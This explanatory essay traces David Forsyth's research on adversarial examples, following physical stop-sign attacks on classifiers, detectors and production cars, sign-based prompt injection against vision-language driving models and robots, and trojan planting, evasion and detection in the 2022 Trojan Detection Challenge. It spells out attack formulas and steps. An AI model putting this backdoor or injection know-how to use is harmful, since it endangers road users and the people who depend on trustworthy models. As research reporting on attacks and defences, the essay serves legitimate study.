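# David Forsyth on adversarial attacks, from stop signs to trojans and jailbreaks

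## The July 2017 claim that self-driving cars need not worry

David Forsyth is a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who works on computer vision, the branch of AI concerned with interpreting images. *Dr. David Forsyth*, a biography on the site of TTIC, a Chicago research institute, lists an Oxford doctorate, a full professorship at Berkeley, a widely used textbook and several terms chairing the field's main conference. "I don't really specialize," he told Wranovics (2025) in *For David Forsyth, "Vision is more interesting than anything else"*. Security is a small part of his output. Three of the 41 publications under his name in ML Anthology's *Forsyth, David* deal with attacks on models or defences against them.

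In July 2017 Forsyth and three colleagues published a paper arguing that altered stop signs posed no real threat to self-driving cars. From 2022 he is listed as an organiser or author on competitions and a benchmark that treat two other kinds of attack, trojans and jailbreaks, as security and safety problems. A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone puts into a model during training and that stays dormant until a particular input activates it. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Almost all of this work is joint, so a statement in one of the papers shows what the group agreed to publish and is weaker evidence of what Forsyth himself thought.

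### Adversarial examples, classifiers and detectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The alteration, or perturbation, can be too small for a person to notice. The simplest recipe for an image is the fast sign method:

X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇J)

Here X is the image as a grid of pixel values, and J is the cost, which measures how far the model's answer is from the correct label. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower J. The attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the gradient ∇J to find which way to move each pixel to raise J. Taking only the sign of the gradient means that every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, up or down. Shifting one pixel this way does almost nothing, but shifting a hundred thousand, all in directions that raise the cost, can change the label. Iterative attacks repeat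 the step many times with a smaller ε and recompute the gradient after each one, which gives a finer pattern and usually a higher success rate.

The recipe assumes the attacker can feed pixels straight into the model. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether altered images still cause errors when they reach the model through a camera. They printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, cropped out each picture and ran Inception, an image-recognition model, on the crops. With ε at 16, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, Inception correctly labelled 79.8% of the photographed clean images and 36.4% of the altered ones.

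They also introduced the destruction rate, a measure that the Illinois team later borrowed. It covers images that the model gets right when clean and wrong when altered, and gives the share that the model gets right again once the altered versions are printed and photographed. A high rate therefore means that the attack often fails in print. The rate was 12.5% for the fast method at ε = 16, and 72.2% for an iterative attack that steered each image towards its least likely label, whose finer patterns were more fragile. The phone pointed roughly straight at the page. Kurakin and colleagues had done nothing to make their patterns robust to photography, and they described their results as a lower bound on what an attacker who did so could achieve.

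Inception is a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image. A car needs a detector, which finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels it. A classifier that only receives neatly cropped images of road signs has little use on a road, as Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in October 2017 in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. The distinction also matters for the July paper, because most of the evidence for physical attacks at that time came from classifiers.

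### SafetyNet, three months earlier

Forsyth was already working on a defence. In April 2017, *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) described a classifier with a built-in detector for adversarial examples. The three presented the paper at ICCV, a leading vision conference, later that year. They hypothesised that an adversarial example gets its wrong label by switching on an unusual combination of units in the network's late layers. SafetyNet therefore rounds the activity of each unit in those layers to one of two or four levels and passes the resulting code to a second model, which compares it with codes from known natural and adversarial images. If the code resembles the adversarial ones, the system rejects the image.

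The rounding is meant to hinder attacks that follow gradients, such as those of the fast sign family, because a rounded value has no useful gradient. The comparison step makes these attacks harder still, because similarity falls off so steeply that small changes to most images barely affect the alarm's output. Another rule rejects any image for which the classifier's top two scores are too close.

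The strongest test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, was a version of the DeepFool attack that tried to fool the classifier and evade the alarm at the same time. It succeeded on 22.0% of images against SafetyNet's alarm and on 96.2% against an earlier, more conventional alarm. The second-choice rule reduced those figures to 8.3% and 35.4%, but it also rejected about 7% of clean images. Against a simple fast sign attack, however, the older alarm let through fewer images than SafetyNet, 1.9% compared with 6.9%. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, later rebuilt SafetyNet for handwritten digits, because the original code was unpublished, and got past it on 98 of 100 images.

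The introduction is better evidence of Forsyth's views than the scores. In it, the three authors wrote that adversarial examples matter in practice because physical ones exist, and that this suggested neural networks were then "unusable in some image classification applications". They gave the example of a small physical change that reliably turns a stop sign into a "go faster sign". So Forsyth was not sceptical of the threat at first. He and Jiajun Lu, another of the three, put their names to a paper with the opposite headline three months later, in July.

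### The stop-sign experiments

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, the July paper by Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and Forsyth, starts from a gap in the printed-page experiments. A camera on a moving car views a sign from many distances and angles, and nobody had shown that one pattern could work across them.

The team collected images of stop signs and made altered versions with three attack methods, among them the fast sign method and an iterative one. They aimed some attacks at a classifier and others at YOLO, a fast and popular detector that divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes and labels for each cell. They then printed the signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran YOLO on the photographs. The results for the iterative attack on the detector carry most of the argument:

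| Distance | Clean signs detected | Altered signs detected | Altered as a share of clean | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 65% | 29% | 45% | 32% |
| 1.5 m | 28% | 27% | 96% | 86% |

At half a metre the attack plainly works. Out of 100 signs, YOLO detects 65 when they are clean and 29 when they are altered. The relative detection rate, the second figure divided by the first, is 45%. At 1.5 metres, the perturbation prevents only one detection in 100, the relative rate is 96%, and the destruction rate rises from 32% to 86%. The authors concluded that the adversarial effect depends on scale and fades as the camera moves away.

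They also ran a test on a road. They printed clean and altered signs on 34 by 44 inch posters, cut them out and fixed them one at a time to a real stop sign. Then they drove a Lincoln MKZ towards it several times, with a webcam on the windscreen recording two frames a second and the detector running on a computer in the car. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one run it mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames and labelled the rest correctly. They attributed the two errors to low resolution and the detector's ordinary error rate.

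In a small laboratory test, viewing angle mattered as well as distance. From one angle, with the camera about 20 centimetres from a poster, YOLO consistently labelled the altered sign a toilet but still detected the clean sign.

### What the table supports

YOLO found 29% of the altered signs from 0.5 metres and 27% from 1.5 metres. Its detection rate for clean signs fell from 65% to 28%, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the relative rate. An equally fair reading is that the extra distance reduced detection of clean signs about as much as the attack had already reduced detection of altered ones at 0.5 metres.

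The 86% destruction rate at 1.5 metres is most plausibly a share of the signs whose clean version YOLO also found from that distance, since YOLO found only 27% of all the altered prints there. If so, it describes roughly the easiest quarter of the signs, which were large or clear enough for YOLO to detect from a metre farther away, and it is not very surprising that YOLO found the altered versions of those too. The authors knew that YOLO missed small signs whether or not they had been altered. They also took several photographs in each setting to separate the detector's random errors from the attack's effect, which makes the individual percentages more trustworthy but does not fix the problem with the baseline.

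One result did not fit the thesis: when the team used the fast sign method against the classifier and then showed the prints to YOLO, the perturbation did more damage at 1.5 metres than at 0.5. They suggested that attacks on the classifier gave coarser patterns, which a camera can still resolve from farther away. If so, attacks do not always weaken with distance, because each pattern works over a range of distances that depends on its coarseness, which an attacker can choose.

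None of the attacks was designed to survive a change of view. The authors also conceded that their attack on YOLO was inefficient. It disturbed all of the detector's outputs, including box coordinates, when an attacker would only need to lower the confidence that a stop sign is present. But they gave the attacks a much larger ε than was usual and reported that smaller values did even worse, so they did not handicap the attacks by keeping the perturbations small. The experiments are decent evidence that attacks designed for a single view fail when the view changes, but poor evidence about an attacker who has planned for the change.

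### Many frames and a majority vote

The authors based "no need to worry" on these measurements and an argument about video. A car approaching a sign records many frames. If the perturbation works only within a narrow range of distances, the car will still detect the sign correctly in most frames, and its control system can take a rolling majority vote. The authors expected the vote to start well because the first frames come from far away, where they thought attacks were weakest.

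Voting works well against random errors but not against an error that recurs in most frames, and the authors remarked that adversarial effects, unlike ordinary detector mistakes, are "quite consistent" within a given setting. The argument therefore depends on the effect disappearing when the setting changes, which they had shown only for attacks that were not built to persist. The fast sign result also gives reason to doubt that early frames are safe. Detection at 1.5 metres was so low that a strict majority vote would have missed the clean sign as well, though a full-sized metal sign is much easier to detect than an A4 print.

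Later tests on real cars partly support the idea. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks designed to hide signs on four commercial car models, using 30 combinations of attack, car and sign. In 28 of these, the attack failed on every run. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

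One likely reason is that three of the four models kept a detected sign in memory until the car had driven past it. The researchers showed a sign for as little as one second, hid it for a minute and then drove on, and the car still responded to it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work whenever the system could detect the sign, which is harder than defeating a majority vote by fooling the system in most frames.

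This is close to what the Illinois team had in mind, and it suggests they were right to look at the whole system rather than single images. But it does not show that the cars are safe. The two remaining combinations, both against stop-sign recognition in one model, succeeded on every run, and that model was among the three with the memory. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since one false detection is enough. Wang and colleagues also drove at only 5 miles an hour and repeated each test three times, so their figures are a better guide to how unevenly attacks carry over between cars than to the exact odds of success.

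### The title and the open question

The body of the July paper is more careful than its title, which has a capitalised "NO". The conclusion calls the evidence preliminary, limits the finding to existing methods, the team's own dataset and a controlled experiment, and says that "we might not need to worry" in many real circumstances. The abstract and discussion both leave open whether anyone can construct examples that are adversarial under many or most viewing conditions. The team thought that such a construction should reveal a great deal about how deep networks represent patterns. If it was impossible, they saw a good prospect that adversarial examples would become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

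That is a conditional forecast, and a fair one. A reader who saw only the title would have taken the condition as already met.

### The replies

The first response came five days later, when the news site Quartz reported what two of the best-known researchers on the subject thought of the paper. Ian Goodfellow of Google, a co-author of the printed-page experiments, drew the opposite conclusion from the results, saying "the adversarial examples do clearly interfere" with the stop-sign detector. The half-metre row of the table supports his reading. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University agreed with Goodfellow and added that a more sophisticated attacker would simply craft a pattern to work from different angles.

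OpenAI had already done that. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, began by confirming the Illinois observation. An ordinary perturbation made Inception label a picture of a kitten as a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. He then made a kitten image that kept the wrong label when rescaled, and another that also withstood rotation, shifting and added noise.

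The method, which he and his co-authors named expectation over transformation, moves the change of view inside the attack. An ordinary attack asks which perturbation most raises the probability of the wrong label for this one image. The new one asks which perturbation most raises it on average, over a whole range of ways in which the image might reach the model. In the notation of Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, the attacker looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

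E[ log P(y_t | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

where x is the original image, y_t is the label the attacker wants, t is a randomly chosen transformation such as a rotation or a change of scale, and E is the average over all of them. The second term penalises visible differences between the altered and the original image, and λ sets how heavily. In practice the attacker draws a few random transformations, applies them to the current image, computes the gradient through them, adjusts the pixels and repeats with a fresh draw. A detail that helps from only one viewpoint gets no support from the other draws and washes out.

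Athalye and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images with 1,000 random transformations each, and on average the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. They also printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern designed to make the classifier call it a rifle. The classifier did so in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints and called it a turtle in two, so a majority vote over the photographs would return "rifle".

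The open question was answered yes for classifiers within a week, but it remained open for cars, because the kitten and the turtle fooled Inception, which does not have to find an object in a street scene before labelling it. In October, Lu and colleagues also objected that the kitten built to survive both scaling and rotation looked obviously tampered with. That objection is weaker for stop signs, because drivers are used to seeing dirt and stickers on them. The objection about detectors was sound in July and held until December, when *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) reported the first patterns that fooled them.

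Forsyth's comment to Quartz was much milder than his paper's title. He said the paper addressed a small question, whether straightforward adversarial examples of the traditional kind would work on self-driving cars, and was only the beginning of finding out how such examples behave in the real world. "The correct conclusion is 'more research is needed,'" he said.

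## The October 2017 paper and the attacks that then fooled detectors

The July paper left open whether anyone could make a stop sign that stays adversarial as a car drives towards it. In the same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) reported signs that seemed to do so. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, they designed posters and stickers that made a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. One of the group, Bo Li, was then a machine learning researcher at Berkeley and later became Forsyth's colleague and co-author at Illinois.

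Like expectation over transformation, their method averages over many views, but many of these views were real photographs of signs from different distances and angles. A mask confined the perturbation to areas where it could pass for graffiti, and a penalty kept it away from colours that a printer cannot reproduce. When the researchers put black and white stickers on a real sign, the classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in every laboratory photograph, taken from 5 to 40 feet, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 mph. However, the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand before the classifier received it.

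Lu and colleagues, the same four Illinois authors as in July, based their October reply on that step. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the other group's images and videos. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object and then labels each one. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published images. In the videos they found altered signs about as well as clean ones, and in full-resolution footage Faster R-CNN found even small, distant signs. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates because they thought the effects were too strong to need significance tests.

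### Why a detector might be harder to fool

Lu and colleagues gave four reasons why a hand-cropped sign is a poor substitute for the images a detector has to handle. Cropping tightly to the sign and resizing the crop to a standard size makes a distant sign look much like a near one with less detail, which removes most of the effect of distance and slant. The crops were also only 32 by 32 pixels, which may leave an attacker fewer pixels to change, whereas each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64.

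Detectors also place their boxes loosely. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and a common threshold is 0.5. A box of the right size can therefore be off by a third of its width to one side and still pass, so an adversarial pattern has to work wherever it lands in the box. The fourth reason was that YOLO also uses pixels outside the box, so the surroundings may help it recognise the sign.

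They also found the result odd on theoretical grounds. A classifier can be accurate on ordinary photographs only if adversarial images are rare among them. A sign that fools it from every distance and angle implies a family of adversarial images, varying in two angles and a scale, and they saw no reason why a network's errors should match the geometry of viewing. They thought it simpler to assume that the cropping had removed the effect of viewpoint. The plastic turtle that a classifier took for a rifle is evidence that such families exist and that an attacker can search for them.

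In a later version of their paper, Eykholt and colleagues replied that detectors were outside its scope, but they retested the stickers with looser, randomly placed crops. The classifier then gave a wrong label 90% of the time, and the speed-limit label 70% of the time, so careful cropping had helped the attack but wasn't necessary for it.

The October paper claims less than its predecessor. Forsyth and his co-authors wrote that they "do not claim that detectors are necessarily immune", only that nobody had yet shown a physical adversarial example that fools one. They described the July result as a failure to produce such examples, a much weaker claim than "no need to worry", and called their existence "a question of the first importance". They also guessed that a pattern that fools a detector occasionally, from the right viewpoint, was more likely to exist than one that works everywhere.

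### December 2017: three of the four authors fool a detector

The evidence arrived two months later, from most of the same team. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* describes an attack on Faster R-CNN that works as follows:

1. Film a camera approaching real stop signs. The team took 22 videos and five varied frames from each, and used 12 of the videos to build the attack and the rest to check it.
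2. Mark the eight corners of the sign in every frame by hand. This gives a mapping from one flat picture of a stop sign, the texture T, to its position and slant in each frame. The mapping also adjusts for brightness.
3. Paste T into all N frames, run the detector and compute the average stop-sign score:

Φ(T) = (1/N) Σᵢ max_b φ(b)

Here b ranges over the boxes the detector proposes for stop signs in frame i, and φ(b) is the detector's stop-sign score for box b.

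4. Work out how each pixel of T affects the average, move every pixel by the smallest possible amount in the direction that lowers it, and repeat hundreds or thousands of times.
5. Print T, cut it out and stick it on a real sign.

A tiny perturbation was enough to fool a detector on a single image, but a pattern that worked across many views had to change the sign drastically. The team made three such patterns, and all of them reliably fooled Faster R-CNN when pasted into video. When printed, two of the three mostly failed. Across all the physical tests of one of those two, the detector found the altered sign in 121 of 185 frames and a clean sign nearby in 109 of 187.

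The third pattern, which the team had left to run much longer, was far more extreme. These are the frames in which the detectors found the brighter of its two printed versions:

| Background | Distance | Altered sign, Faster R-CNN | Clean sign, Faster R-CNN | Altered sign, YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Far | 0 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Trees | Medium | 1 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
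| Trees | Near | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Sky | Far | 0 of 28 | 0 of 24 | 11 of 28 |
| Sky | Medium | 0 of 13 | 2 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Sky | Near | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

Against trees, the attack worked at every distance. Against the sky, Faster R-CNN never found the altered sign at far or medium range, but this is very weak evidence for the attack because it missed nearly all the clean signs there too. The clean signs were also smaller, 20 inches across compared with 30. Up close against the sky, where the detector could find clean signs, it found the altered one in 22 of 24 frames. The authors suspected that the pattern contrasted poorly with the trees, so ordinary camouflage may explain part of their best result.

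They also tried limiting the perturbation to a small patch, which would be more practical for an attacker than replacing the whole face of the sign. This worked only occasionally, on distant signs in edited video. They concluded that a detector's search for boxes acts as a kind of natural defence, which keeps part of the October argument but gives up its main factual claim.

The listed authors are Lu, Sibai and Fabry. Forsyth is not among them, so nobody can cite the paper as his own retraction, even though it overturns a claim he had put his name to in October.

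### Stickers and drive-by tests

In the same month, Li's group reported in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) that small patches, in this case two rectangular stickers on a real sign, could fool YOLO. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues gave the full account in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). The version of YOLO they attacked divides an image into 361 cells with five candidate boxes each, so their method lowers the highest stop-sign probability among the 1,805 boxes. At every step it also moves and rotates the sign at random, because their early patterns had failed whenever the sign changed position in the image. They added a preference for smooth patterns after finding that pixelated ones did worse from farther away, much as the Illinois team had found in July.

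In outdoor video that began 30 feet from the sign, YOLO missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with a poster and 63.5% with stickers. Faster R-CNN, which the group had not designed the attack for, missed it in 40.2% and 18.9% of frames when they ran their outdoor videos through it. They counted every frame without a detected stop sign as a success for the attack, including any in which the detector would have missed a clean sign too. Even so, a majority vote over the YOLO frames would have missed the sign, and the July paper had relied on such a vote for protection.

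Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, ran a better-controlled test. They adapted expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN by attacking all of its proposed regions at once, and altered only the red part of the sign so that a person could still read the white letters. They put a printed sign next to a real one in a parking lot and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame, so it could find a stop sign under those conditions. It recognised one altered sign as a stop sign in 1 of 405 frames, another in none of 445 and a third in none of 367. This settles the October paper's question by showing that physical adversarial examples can fool a detector throughout an approach.

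However, the attack hardly transferred to other models. Six of seven other detectors, including three versions of Faster R-CNN with different internal networks, found the third sign in all 15 test photographs. This suggests that the signs in October may have failed simply because Lu and colleagues tested them on detectors, while the attackers had tuned them to a small classifier. Signs tuned to one model often fail on another, even when both are detectors. The October experiment could not show whether loose boxes and context had made the signs fail or whether the change of model had been enough.

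### Why not just knock the sign over?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) gave a different reason not to worry in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Ian Goodfellow, who had disputed the July paper's conclusion in the press, was a co-author. They pointed out that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. These methods take no knowledge of machine learning and work on every model in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

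This is a better argument than the July paper's, because it still holds when the adversarial attack works. But human drivers and road crews will notice a fallen sign, while stickers that look like graffiti could stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny, but thought this made subtlety an advantage for the attacker rather than a requirement. The argument also barely addresses patterns that make a car detect a sign where there is none.

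More broadly, they complained that researchers kept studying tiny perturbations when real attackers had no reason to keep their changes small. Forsyth's next paper on attacks did not require changes to be small.

### Large changes that look natural

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, made large changes to an image's colour or texture while trying to keep it realistic. Li, by then at Illinois, and Forsyth were two of the five authors. The paper appeared in 2020 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Li had worked on the stop-sign attacks that Forsyth disputed in October 2017, and her group shared data for the October paper and commented on the draft. She and Forsyth worked together again, on trojans, from 2022.

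For the colour attack, they removed the colour from a photograph and gave it to a network that recolours grey images, guided by a few hints about which colours go where. They then adjusted the hints until the classifier gave the label they wanted. To keep the result plausible, they held constant the colours that the network predicted with high confidence, such as the grey of a road, and changed things like umbrellas, which could be any colour. The texture attack used texture from a similar-looking image of the target category.

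With full access to the classifier, the attacks produced the chosen label in 98 to 100% of cases on three standard models. They also succeeded more often than older attacks against some simple defences. After JPEG compression, which tends to remove fine noise, the colour attack succeeded on 38 to 52% of images, compared with 13% for an iterative attack of the kind used on the stop signs. Results against feature squeezing, a defence that reduces the number of colours or blurs the image, varied widely with the setting.

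They also tested adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to a model's training data. The colour attack succeeded on 10 to 19% of images against a model trained this way, and the older attack on 1.4%. But the team had designed the images for a different network, and the colour attack had a similar success rate (7 to 17%) against a version of the defended network without adversarial training. Most of the protection against the colour attack therefore came from the change of model.

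People shown an altered image beside its original picked the altered one as the real photograph about 48% of the time for colour changes and 43% for texture changes. A rate of 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

Bhattad and colleagues wrote that widely deployed models are vulnerable and that the field needs better defences. One of their demonstrations made a captioning model replace "stop sign" with "cat sitting". But every test used digital images, and none involved a detector or a car, so the paper does not contradict Forsyth's October 2017 paper. Still, with this paper Forsyth helped build stronger attacks two years after arguing that existing ones posed little danger on the road.

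### Vehicles and robots in 2025 and 2026

Researchers had meanwhile moved on to real cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. In broader tests by Wang and colleagues, all but two combinations of attack, car and sign failed. This supports the Illinois group's point that we can infer little about a particular car from success against one model in a laboratory. Wang's group also calculated that some attacks with single-frame success rates of 50 to 90% drop to 6.6% or less once the car stores signs it has already detected.

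One of those two used the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues. In their transfer test, the method had fooled Faster R-CNN in only 18.9% of outdoor frames, yet it reliably hid the stop sign from one production car. So a poor laboratory result doesn't guarantee safety either, and the advice not to worry was wrong for at least that car.

Newer work on making false signs appear is stronger evidence against the July paper. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design patterns that look like logos or street art but that detectors classify as traffic signs. The attack succeeded 83.3% of the time across varied distances, angles and lighting, and 97% of the time on the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands. A person could wear such a pattern on a shirt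 or put it on the back of a van, and an attacker can't get the same effect by knocking over a sign. A car's memory for detected signs also helps this kind of attack.

Defences have improved as well. *AdROD* (2026) describes a hardened detector in a simulated car. The car starts to brake once the detector has found a stop sign in three frames within a short period, at least two of them consecutive. At 40 km/h, one version never missed a stop at a sign with an adversarial patch, and another rarely did. This supports judging the whole system over several frames, though the test covered only one scenario.

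Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words, may follow written instructions they see in a scene, a weakness that nobody was discussing in 2017. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for wordings, colours and placements of signs that would redirect these models. The signs worked 81.8% of the time against a research driving model, and their best success rate against a small robotic vehicle was over 87%. In one example, the driving model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on after the researchers slightly changed the sign's colours. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% on a ground vehicle across changes in distance, lighting, text rotation and motion blur. In edited street scenes from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not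 be it!* (2026), a model told to drive ahead obeyed a billboard that read "TURN RIGHT" and ignored a "Road Closed" sign.

The July argument about distance hardly applies to these attacks, because fine perturbations fade as the camera moves away but large lettering is meant to be legible from far off. The tests so far have used research models and small robots rather than production cars. Simple defences can also help a lot. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, stopped every attack on a sorting robot by masking all text before the model received the image. A car cannot do the same, since it has to read road signs. Their other defences, a warning in the model's instructions and a second check of its plan, stopped between 75% and 100% of attacks.

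## Trojans as a security problem, 2022 to 2023

In 2022 Forsyth returned to security with *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022), a paper aimed at preventing the theft of models that companies rent out over the internet. A customer never receives the model but can send it thousands of inputs and train a copy on the answers. Mantas Mazeika, the lead author, was a doctoral student at Illinois, where Bo Li and Forsyth worked. They presented the paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

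### Spoiling a stolen copy

A classifier's full output is a list of probabilities, one for each label. A thief can usually train a better copy from the whole list than from the top label alone, so companies can protect themselves by withholding most of the list. According to Mazeika and colleagues, OpenAI's service returned 2% of the available values and AI21 Studio's returned 0.03%. But withholding values also deprives honest customers of useful information and makes the model harder for outsiders to examine.

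The alternative in the paper is to return the whole list with small errors that do as much damage as possible to a copy. Each answer changes the copy's weights in proportion to

Σᵢ yᵢ gᵢ

where yᵢ is the probability that the owner returns for label i, and gᵢ is the change in the weights that would make the copy favour that label. The owner picks a direction z in which to push the copy's weights, then looks for altered probabilities ỹ that maximise

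Σᵢ ỹᵢ ⟨gᵢ, z⟩

while keeping the total change to the list below a limit ε. The term ⟨gᵢ, z⟩ measures how far label i pushes the copy in direction z. The best solution is therefore simple: take probability from the labels that push least in that direction and give it to the one that pushes most, until the changes reach ε. The owner can't see the copy, so a stand-in network supplies the gᵢ. Using the same z for every query makes the errors build up instead of cancelling out.

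In the main example, a thief copied a classifier for CIFAR-10, the set of photographs on which Forsyth had tested SafetyNet. Without a defence, the copy got 9% of test images wrong. The new defence raised this to 16.4%, compared with 12.6% for the best earlier method, and lowered the original model's accuracy by one percentage point. A copy that is right 84% of the time may still be worth stealing when the original is right 93% of the time. When the team limited the average change to the probabilities to 0.1, the copy's error rose only to 9.5%, so the defence needs fairly large changes to work. They also trained the stand-in on the thief's own queries, which in practice would be mixed with other users' queries.

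The three authors warned that a thief can use a copied model to prepare adversarial examples against the original, which "could result in critical failures in downstream applications". This is very different from "no need to worry". Because the paper has only three authors, the warning is better evidence of Forsyth's view than a line from a paper with a dozen, although it is one sentence of motivation in an introduction.

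They also tried to make a stolen copy of a model give a chosen label to one secret image, so that the owner could later prove the theft. This worked in an idealized test with full access to the copy. A trojan attack also plants hidden behaviour in someone else's model.

### How a trojan gets into a model

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier of handwritten digits to read any digit as an 8 on command. The attacker pastes a small black and white square, called the trigger, into some of the training images and labels all of those images "8". Because most of the data is sound, a network trained on it learns to read ordinary digits correctly, but it also learns to read any digit with the square as an 8. Testing the network on ordinary digits will not reveal the problem.

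Besides poisoning the data in this way, an attacker can train the trojan into a model directly and upload it to a sharing site such as Hugging Face, where other people download it and build on it. This gives the attacker more control, because nobody else takes part in the training.

An altered stop sign exploits mistakes that a model already makes, and Forsyth and his co-authors argued in 2017 that those mistakes disappear as the camera moves. A trojan's maker influences what the model learns before deployment. If the training images show the trigger at many sizes and angles, the model can learn to recognise it at all of them, just as it does the sign. A moving camera is then no defence, and a majority vote over many frames would return the attacker's label, so the 2017 arguments don't apply to trojans.

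### The 2022 competition

Forsyth was one of eleven organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), a competition at that year's NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. On the competition's website, the organisers asked how hard it is to detect "hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden". Existing methods at the time caught standard trojans well, but theorists had recently shown that, in simple cases, an attacker can build trojans that are practically undetectable.

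Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues announced the Trojan Detection Challenge with a promise of more than 6,000 neural networks for entrants to examine. They had trained 8,000 by the time they published the results in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Open Philanthropy funded a $50,000 prize pool, and 70 teams made 1,210 submissions.

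All the networks were image classifiers for handwritten digits, small photographs or traffic signs. The triggers were either patches or faint patterns across the whole image. Unlike the object detectors of the 2017 papers, a trojan detector takes an entire network as its input and predicts whether it contains a trojan. The organisers provided three well-known trojan detectors as baselines. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that would make the network output that label. ABS also searches for triggers, but starts by stimulating units inside the network. MNTD runs a set of test inputs through the network and trains a second model to predict from the outputs whether the network is clean.

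Most tracks used AUROC, the probability that a trojan detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

| Track | Task | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell trojaned networks from clean ones | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Analysis: target label | Name the label that the trigger produces | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
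| Analysis: trigger | Find the patch's position and shape | Intersection over union | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Evasive trojans | Plant trojans that the organisers' detectors miss | Highest AUROC of those detectors (lower is better) | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Final round | Detect trojans from the evasive track | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

The near-perfect detection score surprised the organisers, who had made their trojans harder to find than usual. For most of the networks, the winning team detected trojans without searching for a trigger, by fitting a simple model to basic statistics of each layer's weights. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that trojans are hard to insert without leaving traces in the weights, which they called "good news for defenders". Working out what the trigger looked like was much harder, and even the winner's guesses overlapped only partly with the real patches.

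The attackers did well too. Their trojans had to work on more than 97% of images containing the trigger. The organisers' detectors reached an AUROC of 94.1% against standard trojans but only 49.3% against the winning entry. A scoring flaw exaggerated the attackers' success a little. Entrants gained by pushing some detectors well below 50%, although a defender could then reverse those detectors' outputs and do better than chance. Even allowing for the flaw, all the winning entries beat the organisers' own evasive trojans. MNTD did no better than chance against them, although the organisers had trained it on samples of the same trojans. *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?* (2023), a companion paper by Mazeika, Forsyth and six others, likewise found that established detectors do substantially worse against trojans designed to evade them.

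For the final round, the organisers trained 500 trojaned networks using the method of the team that came second in the evasive track. Two teams distinguished these from 500 clean networks with no ranking errors. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a new detector may still catch a trojan that evades existing ones.

The competition's format favoured the defence. The attackers designed their trojans against known detectors, and the defenders then responded to trojans that could no longer change. Entrants in the detection track could also learn from a thousand labelled networks from the same source as the test set, which someone who downloads a single suspicious model would not have. The competition is good evidence that defenders can catch up with a particular attack, but weak evidence about who wins when both sides keep adapting.

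### Language models in 2023

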